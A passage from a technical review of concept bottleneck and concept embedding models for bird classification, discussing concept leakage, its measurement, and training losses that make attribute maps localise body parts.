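|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own species accuracy | 76.9% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
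| Probe on concept scores | 69.7% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 57.2% |
| Gap in points | 7.2 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Probe on vectors | 75.0% | 68.6% | – | – |

The probe on the vectors nearly matches or slightly exceeds the model's own accuracy, so the gap is unlikely to arise only because linear probes are too weak. However, a more flexible probe might still find extra information in the scores.

The CBM's gaps are a baseline for judging the CEM's. A strict CBM has no path around its scores, so its gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels must have another cause, perhaps that its class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network while the probe was trained afterwards. The CEM's gap with the same labels is 7.2 points, only twice as large. The evidence that information bypasses the CEM's scores is much stronger with instance-level labels, where the gap is 15.3 points for the CEM and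 1.0 for the CBM.

A further check compared the CEM's rounded scores with the class-level attribute lists of the 200 species. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only about 4 of 112 entries. But in about a fifth of the photographs, the model predicted a species other than the one with the closest list.

Rounding the concept scores to yes or no doesn't reliably remove species information from them. It lowered the CBM probe's accuracy by 5.1 points with instance-level labels but by only 0.6 with class-level labels, where the pattern of yes and no answers is enough to suggest the species. Alshami and colleagues nevertheless find that graded scores generally leak more than yes-or-no ones.

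Their measure comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, and compares what a predicted concept and its true label reveal about the class:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. This measure of leakage can be low even when a model bypasses its concepts completely. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the standard CBM scored 0.052, the CEM 0.098 and an energy-based model called ECBM 0.002. ECBM's concepts looked almost free of leakage because the model predicted the class from the image instead of from the concepts.

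In another test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels no longer describe the pictures, so a model that predicts classes only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. Higher accuracy shows that the model's design lets other class information through, but not how much the model uses that information when the labels are correct.

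### Why a concept map cannot show a bypass

A concept map explains the score $p$, but the CEM's class predictor receives the vector $\hat c$. Take a CEM with perfect concept maps and add to $c^+$ a vector $u(x)$ that depends on the photograph, chosen so that

$$w^+\cdot u(x)=0\quad\text{for every photograph } x$$

The score formula contains $c^+$ only through $w^+\cdot c^+$, so $p$ stays the same on every image. So do all maps calculated from the score as a function of the image, and the results of all tests that hide part of the image and measure the change in the score. But the vector passed to the class predictor changes by $p\,u(x)$. Since $c^+$ has 16 numbers and the condition rules out one direction, $u$ can vary in the other 15.

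The added vector could encode the shape of the bill or the water behind the bird. Adding it would not change a model's localisation scores, even if the model then identified species partly by the water. A map of the species prediction might highlight the water, but it would not show which concept's vector carried that information. Because the vectors can carry information that the concept scores do not, occluding a part could change a CEM's species prediction while hardly changing its concept scores.

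### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that may use only the listed concepts can't distinguish classes that differ only in other ways. If the list omits scales, for example, the model will struggle to recognise reptiles.

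Espinosa Zarlenga reduced CUB to 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which has little room for leakage, correctly classified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model that also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to the class predictor correctly classified 73.3%, and it predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the CBM did. The hybrid also responded better to corrections.

The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$, under two conditions:

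$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

$R$ stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. Under the first condition, the remainders contain all the information the image provides about the class beyond the true concepts. Under the second, the information that a concept itself adds about the class is in the part that a correction changes. The paper calls the second condition "localization", but it refers to a location in the model's representation, not in the photograph.

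Corrections may not work even when leakage is benign. The paper reports that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. To fix this, it adds a training loss on the species prediction made when every concept has its true value. With this loss, those models responded again. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid model's five largest weights for each species were then also among the independent CBM's five largest, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

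The overlap is not enough to support Espinosa Zarlenga's inference that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does, because 500 small weights can jointly outweigh five large ones. The hybrid model's accuracy was also 26 points higher, so the unlabelled numbers must have decided many of its predictions.

The paper also argues that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Such a model can't describe everything that distinguishes the birds, but its decision depends only on the concept scores, so a user who has them can reproduce the decision, even when it is wrong. A user of the hybrid model can't do that from the named scores alone.

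Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless and don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy, but they say "it should be identified before the accuracy is credited to the concepts". They regard CUB as an incomplete dataset, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga describes its 112 concepts as complete by construction. Both are right, because the class-level lists identify every species, while the instance-level labels identify only 37.5% of the birds. Incompleteness is therefore a good reason for a model to use additional evidence when it learns from instance-level labels, which record what is visible in each photograph, but a weaker one when it learns from class-level lists. Even with class-level lists, extra information can help if the model predicts some concepts wrongly.

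The definition of benign leakage doesn't specify where the extra information should come from. Its first condition covers anything in the image that helps predict the class, including both an unlisted bill shape and the water behind a seabird. Espinosa Zarlenga considers reliance on shortcuts such as the water a legitimate concern, but a general problem of neural networks rather than one specific to concept models. The difference between the two sources matters a great deal to a birder, because a model that uses the bill will still recognise the seabird on land.

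## Training models to localise attributes

A loss that only compares concept scores with labels does not require a classifier to use the named part. Researchers have therefore added losses that reward well-placed concept maps. The methods differ mainly in how much location information they supply, from a general assumption that attributes are small to a marked region for every attribute in every training photograph.

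### Assuming only that an attribute is small

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, use no part locations. They assume that an attribute occupies one small area, and they add a "concept locator" to CBMs that give each position $p$ its own score $e_c(p)$ for concept $c$. The locator finds the map's peak $p^*$ and multiplies the map by a smooth mask centred there:

$$m(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p^*\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \hat e_c(p)=m(p)\,e_c(p)$$

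The concept score is the average of the masked map $\hat e_c$, so positions far from the peak contribute little. An extra loss penalises the squared difference between the original and masked maps. The mask's width $\sigma$ starts large enough to cover the whole image and shrinks during training, so the peak can still move before the mask suppresses other positions.

This makes the map compact but doesn't determine its location. If the score for yellow wings peaks on the black cap, the mask is centred on the cap and the loss concentrates the map there. Only the labels can move the peak to the wing, and only if some species have one attribute without the other. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the locator may perform poorly with closely related categories and spurious correlations, both of which are present in CUB.

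On CUB, the "keypoint alignment error" fell from 6.892 to 0.959. This error measures how much a map changes when a mask centred on the annotated keypoint is applied, so activation far from the part raises it. However, a compact map around the wrong peak can also have a lower error than one spread over the whole bird, because it contains less activation in total. Part of the sevenfold fall could therefore have occurred without any peak moving to the right part. Species accuracy was 76.1%, close to the 76.7% of an ordinary ResNet.

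### Telling the model which attributes share a part

The Attribute Prototype Network, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, also has a compactness loss, which multiplies each map value by its squared distance from the peak. The network gets an extra list that sorts CUB's attributes into eight groups by body part but doesn't give the position of any part.

The list enters through a decorrelation loss. Let $v_{c,d}$ be the weight that the prototype for attribute $c$ gives to feature $d$, and let $G_l$ be the attributes in group $l$. The loss is

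$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}=\sum_d\sum_l\sqrt{\sum_{c\in G_l}v_{c,d}^2}$$

Suppose two prototypes each give the same feature a weight of 1. If both describe the wing, they add $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) to the loss. If one describes the wing and the other the belly, they add 2. Training therefore favours sharing features between attributes of the same part and using different features for different parts. Using one feature of the head to predict both a yellow wing and a yellow belly, for example, incurs the larger penalty.

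Xu and colleagues counted an attribute as correctly located if the predicted box sufficiently overlapped the annotated part's box. Averaged over six body parts, the success rate was 30.7% for the basic network and 35.2% with prototypes trained only to match each species' attributes. The largest gain came from adding the decorrelation loss, which uses information about which attributes share a part and raised the rate to 49.0%. Adding the compactness loss raised it to 52.8%. A detector trained on part annotations reached 73.6%. The network still confused some neighbouring parts, such as a white belly and a white breast.

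ProtoCBM uses a similar list of ten groups, although Huang and colleagues describe its training as free of location annotations. If $k_c$ is the centre of the map for concept $c$, averaged over positions and weighted by the map's values, its prediction alignment loss is the sum of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grp}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{\substack{c,c'\in G_i\\ c\neq c'}}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{c\in G_i,\;c'\in G_j}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2$$

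where $T$ is the number of groups. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{grp}}$ pulls maps for the same part together, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ pushes maps for different parts apart. Neither term says which group belongs where. If all the wing maps swapped places with an equal number of head maps, the loss would stay the same, so the concept labels have to settle which is which. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ also has no target distance, so it rewards throat and breast maps for being further apart than the throat and breast really are.

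ProtoCBM's two other losses try to make each position in the deep features describe the pixels beneath it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLA}}=\lVert\phi(F_{\text{deep}})-\phi(F_{\text{shallow}})\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}}=\lVert F(A(x))-A(F(x))\rVert^2$$

In the cross-layer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLA}}$, $\phi$ lists how similar each pair of positions is. Two positions that look alike in an early layer, close to the pixels, should also look alike in the last one. The researchers average this loss over several scales. In the cross-image loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}}$, $A$ flips or rotates a picture, and the feature map $F$ should flip or rotate with it. A network could satisfy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}}$ by storing the same summary of the bird at every position, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLA}}$ would penalise that.

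On ResNet18, the standard CBM had a CTS of 22.6. Adding prototypes raised this to 44.6, then adding the cross-layer loss raised it to 51.2, the prediction alignment loss to 57.6 and the cross-image loss to 62.8. Species accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.6%. The switch to prototypes also replaced Grad-CAM++ maps with the model's own, so the later gains are better evidence of the effect of training.

Huang and colleagues also ran a patch-drop test, in which they blacked out the named part and measured concept accuracy again. The models trained with and without the three alignment losses were about equally accurate when the part was visible, but accuracy fell sharply for the model trained with the losses when the part was blacked out. This result doesn't rely on a map, so it suggests that the losses also changed the evidence behind the scores. But the researchers didn't black out other parts for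 comparison, so the model trained with the losses may just be more sensitive to damaged pictures.

### Taking locations from another model

The locality-aware CBM (LCBM) gets approximate locations from CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. Jeon and colleagues cut each photograph into patches and use CLIP to score how well each patch fits each concept's name. For each patch, they consider only the seven best-fitting concepts. They train one prototype per concept, partly through an additional species-classification task, and keep the three of the seven whose prototypes are most similar to the patch. This gives a target map $T_c$ for each concept. The localisation loss then compares the concept's own map $V_c$ with the target:

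$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=\sum_c D_{\text{KL}}(V_c\,\Vert\,T_c)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The training needs no human location labels, but it carries over CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP gives a yellow head a high score for "yellow wing", the loss can pull the wing map towards the head. Patches 32 pixels wide gave worse localisation than 56-pixel ones, probably because CLIP can't easily recognise a part from such a small piece.

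LCBM's highlighted areas on CUB contained the annotated point more often than those of LF-CBM, an earlier label-free model, but part of that gain probably came from larger areas. The highlighted area covered an average of 51.2% of the part's box, up from 37.6%, while intersection over union rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. If these averages came from a single image, the highlighted area would have grown from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the size of the box. The evidence of better localisation is stronger for photographs of cars, where intersection over union rose from 18.2% to 30.4%. LCBM's scores also fell more than LF-CBM's when the researchers deleted the named part, which a larger highlighted area can't explain.

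In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to keep a classifier from using evidence from the wrong object. A concept such as "head: streamlined front profile" could describe a fish or the person holding it. Their object-aware CBM finds objects by clustering, without needing to know their classes, and multiplies each concept map by a mask of the target object before pooling it into a score. This should keep the angler's head from counting as the fish's, but the mask covers the whole object, so it can't keep a bird's head from counting as its wing. The model also describes each concept as a part paired with an attribute. To test how well these concepts match the image, the researchers built two sets of masks for the pairs from existing part datasets, according to the paper's slides.

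### Learning from a few dozen keypoints

Ramachandram's part-factorised CBM uses human part locations, though it needs very few. It has 12 part queries, and a fixed table assigns each part-related concept to one of them. Every wing concept, for example, gets its information from the vector that the wing query collects. To collect it, query $k$ gives each patch $p$ a score:

$$S_k(p)=\frac{q_k\cdot K(p)}{\sqrt d}+\log g(p)-\frac{\lVert p-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

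A patch scores higher if its features $K(p)$ match the query $q_k$, both vectors of length $d$, and if it has a higher estimated probability $g(p)$ of being on the bird. It scores lower if it is far from $\mu_k$, the part's expected position, which starts as an average over annotated photographs. The model converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. An alignment loss pulls the average position of the attention towards the keypoint in each annotated photograph.

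Ramachandram varied how many training photographs had keypoints for this loss, and counted how often the attention peak fell within one patch of the keypoint:

| Photographs with keypoints | Peaks near the keypoint | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With 27 photographs, the model localises attributes three-quarters as well as it does with all 5,394. Those photographs cover at most 27 of the 200 species, so what the queries learn about finding a part must carry over to species without keypoints. This is probably much easier because the features come from DINOv3, a large pretrained network.

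The keypoints also seem to improve accuracy slightly. Ramachandram writes that accuracy without keypoints stays within a point of the fully supervised baseline, but the reported figures, 86.4% and 88.95%, differ by about 2.5 points. The first 27 photographs close most of that gap.

Ramachandram calls the localisation a "structural guarantee" because a wing concept can't use the vector from the beak query. This guarantees which vector a concept uses, but not which part of the photograph that vector comes from. The model without keypoints has the same fixed table, yet only 8% of its peaks are near the right keypoint, about the same as choosing patches at random on a typical bird. Even when a query is well placed, the DINOv3 features it collects can carry information from elsewhere on the bird.

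A correct location doesn't ensure a correct concept either. In one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the attention was on the right part, but three concepts had wrong scores of at least 0.97.

Better localisation can accompany more leakage. When Ramachandram trained the concepts and species together, 70.8% of peaks were near the keypoint and species accuracy was 89.0%. Training the species predictor afterwards, on frozen concept scores, gave 64.2% and 77.1% respectively. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of the model trained in sequence but barely affected the jointly trained one. Ramachandram's explanation is that the exact values of the jointly trained scores carry species information that the yes-or-no attributes don't.

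### EA-CBM: supervising the map and the score

EA-CBM, the "evidence-aligned" model that Yan and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the most location information of these methods. During training, it receives a region for each annotated, visible part whose attribute is present. On CUB, this region is a square around the part's keypoint, whose sides are 12% to 32% as long as the longer side of the bird's bounding box. Other datasets supply masks or boxes. After training, the model needs only the photograph.

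Each concept score in EA-CBM is the average of an evidence map, $e_c(p)=w_c\cdot F(p)+b_c$. The model is trained with three region losses in addition to the usual concept and species losses. At each training step, the region losses apply to one of the concepts present in each annotated photograph, and rare concepts are oversampled.

**Region-filter matching** teaches the model which weights go with which region. Let $r$ be the average of the features inside the annotated region. The loss is

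$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(r,w_c)/\tau_m)}{\sum_d\exp(\cos(r,w_d)/\tau_m)}$$

where $d$ runs over the concepts with a label for that photograph and $\tau_m=0.12$. The features of a yellow wing should be more similar to the weights for "yellow wing" than to those for "yellow belly" or "brown wing". If these were the only two concepts competing and the similarities were 0.6 and 0.5, the right concept would get 70% of the total and the loss would be 0.36. One oddity is that "solid wing" also competes with "yellow wing" for the same region, even when both labels are correct.

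**Spatial grounding** controls the rest of the map. With the constant removed, $\tilde e_c=e_c-b_c$, and with $s(u)=\log(1+e^u)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grnd}}=\frac{1}{2}\Big[\underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\;s(-\tilde e_c/\tau_g)+\underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\;s(\tilde e_c/\tau_g)\Big]$$

with $\tau_g=0.2$. Negative evidence inside the region and positive evidence outside it both raise the loss. Because the two areas have separate averages, a tiny eye counts as much as the rest of the picture.

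**Matched perturbation** works on the score. Training covers the named part with a soft-edged mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise, and does the same to control regions on the same object. The controls are other parts of similar size or shifted copies of the part's mask. If $\Delta_{\text{part}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the resulting drops in the raw concept score, the loss for one control is

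$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}=s\big(\delta-(\Delta_{\text{part}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})\big)+\frac{1}{2}\,s(\delta-\Delta_{\text{part}})+\frac{1}{2}\,\psi(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})$$

where $\delta=0.25$ and $\psi$ grows with the size of the change in either direction. The loss is low if covering the part lowers the score a lot and covering the control hardly changes it. Suppose covering the yellow wing lowers the score by 1.5 and covering the head lowers it by 0.2. The loss is then 0.44. With the two drops reversed, as in a model that uses the cap, it is 2.60.

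The next table compares the full model's CTS with the best of the twelve existing CBMs on each dataset, and with the same model trained without the three region losses. (MonuMAI contains photographs of building facades.)

| Dataset | Best existing CBM | EA-CBM, no region losses | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0 | 39.9 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
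| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 33.2 | 99.4 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 17.8 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 64.8 | 99.9 |

Without the region losses, EA-CBM localises worse than the best existing model on every dataset, so its design alone doesn't explain the high scores. Most of the existing models also had no part locations to learn from. PGCM had them but still localised far less well than EA-CBM.

Here too, a little location information improves localisation considerably. With regions for only 200 of CUB's 3,994 training photographs, CTS reached 81.7. When Yan and colleagues also restricted the attribute labels to those 200 photographs in another experiment, CTS was 85.5, well above that of any existing model, but the scores predicted the attributes much less well than with full labels.

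With the transformer version of CLIP, EA-CBM's species accuracy on CUB is 86.0%, the highest in the comparison. With the convolutional version, EA-CBM still has the best CTS, at 76.2, but its species accuracy is only 54.3%, compared with 67.1% for a plain linear classifier on the same network's features. Yan and colleagues don't report results for the convolutional version without the region losses, so it isn't clear whether localisation caused the lower accuracy.

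### What each loss changes

Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM on CUB once with each combination of the three region losses. Average precision measures how well the scores predict the attributes. The last column gives the share of cases in a removal test where removing the named part lowered the score more than removing control regions did. A model that treated all regions alike would get about 50%.

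| Region losses | Species accuracy | Average precision | CTS | Part mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 32.8% | 17.8 | 66.3% |
| Matching | 86.0% | 33.0% | 96.5 | 67.4% |
| Grounding | 86.5% | 31.4% | 86.5 | 65.6% |
| Perturbation | 86.5% | 32.9% | 23.5 | 95.2% |
| Matching and grounding | 86.1% | 32.1% | 98.2 | 66.6% |
| All three | 85.9% | 32.0% | 98.4 | 96.1% |

Species accuracy stays at about 86% and average precision for attributes near 32%, whether or not the maps locate the parts. Random scores would give an average precision of roughly 10%, so the model has learned something about the attributes. But learning where they are didn't help it recognise them. Annotator errors may limit every model here, or the rest of the bird may predict the annotators' labels about as well as the named part does.

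Different losses improve CTS and dependence on the part. The matching and grounding losses raise CTS from 17.8 to 98.2, but removing the part has a larger effect than removing controls in only 66.6% of cases, almost the same as before. The perturbation loss alone raises that share to 95.2% but leaves CTS at 23.5, not far above the level of a random peak. The score can depend on the wing even when the map peaks elsewhere, because a transformer moves information between positions.

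Across the six datasets, removing the named part lowered the full model's scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations. Without the perturbation loss, the drops were 0.10 to 0.84. Removing control regions lowered the scores by at most 0.21, with or without that loss. Adding the perturbation loss to the other two losses had the largest effect on CUB, where it made the average drop 9.5 times larger.

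Models with better-placed maps sometimes also depend more on the part itself. On the faces of CelebA, matching alone raised the share of cases in which the part mattered more from 76.1% to 91.2%. The result may differ from that on CUB because the parts of a face are less correlated with each other than the parts of a bird.

In a further experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the whole image encoder fixed and trained only the layers after it, with all three losses. CTS on CUB was still 95.5, so CLIP's features already contained enough information to find the parts. This suggests that the model without region losses could have found them too, but the concept labels alone hadn't led it to use the information that way.

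### When the measure becomes the target

A high CTS would be informative for a standard CBM because its training includes no information about location. The map would land on the wing only if the wing were useful for predicting the label. Once a loss rewards the map for landing on the wing, a high CTS mainly shows that the model can find wings, and the model might still infer the wing's colour from the species.

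In EA-CBM, the training target is very similar to the test. The Grad-CAM map used for CTS is the positive part of $\tilde e_c$, which the grounding loss shapes directly. On CUB, the training regions are squares centred on the same kind of keypoint that the CTS window must contain. LCBM has a similar overlap because its localisation loss adjusts the Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed, and Jeon and colleagues test the model with Grad-CAM.

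The test photographs are new, so a CTS of 98.4 still shows that a model has learned to find parts on birds it hasn't trained on. But training a model to localise attributes makes a well-placed map weaker evidence that the model's score is based on that part. The model trained with matching and grounding has nearly perfect maps, yet its scores depend on the parts hardly more than those of a model whose maps are close to random.

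Yan and colleagues conclude that researchers should train and evaluate future CBMs for "concept semantics, spatial alignment, and regional response selectivity" together. In their experiments, average precision measures semantics, CTS measures alignment, and the removal test measures selectivity, or dependence. The results on CUB support measuring all three, because CTS rose by 80 points with no gain in average precision, and the perturbation loss changed dependence by almost 30 points with little effect on CTS or average precision.

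However, training for all three also trains the model to pass the removal test. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by filling the removed part with the average colour of the rest of the picture during the test, instead of the mixture used in training. But both fills erase the whole part, so a model that detects only whether a wing is visible and infers its colour from the species could still pass. Repainting the wing would be a better check, because none of the three region losses trains the model on that change.
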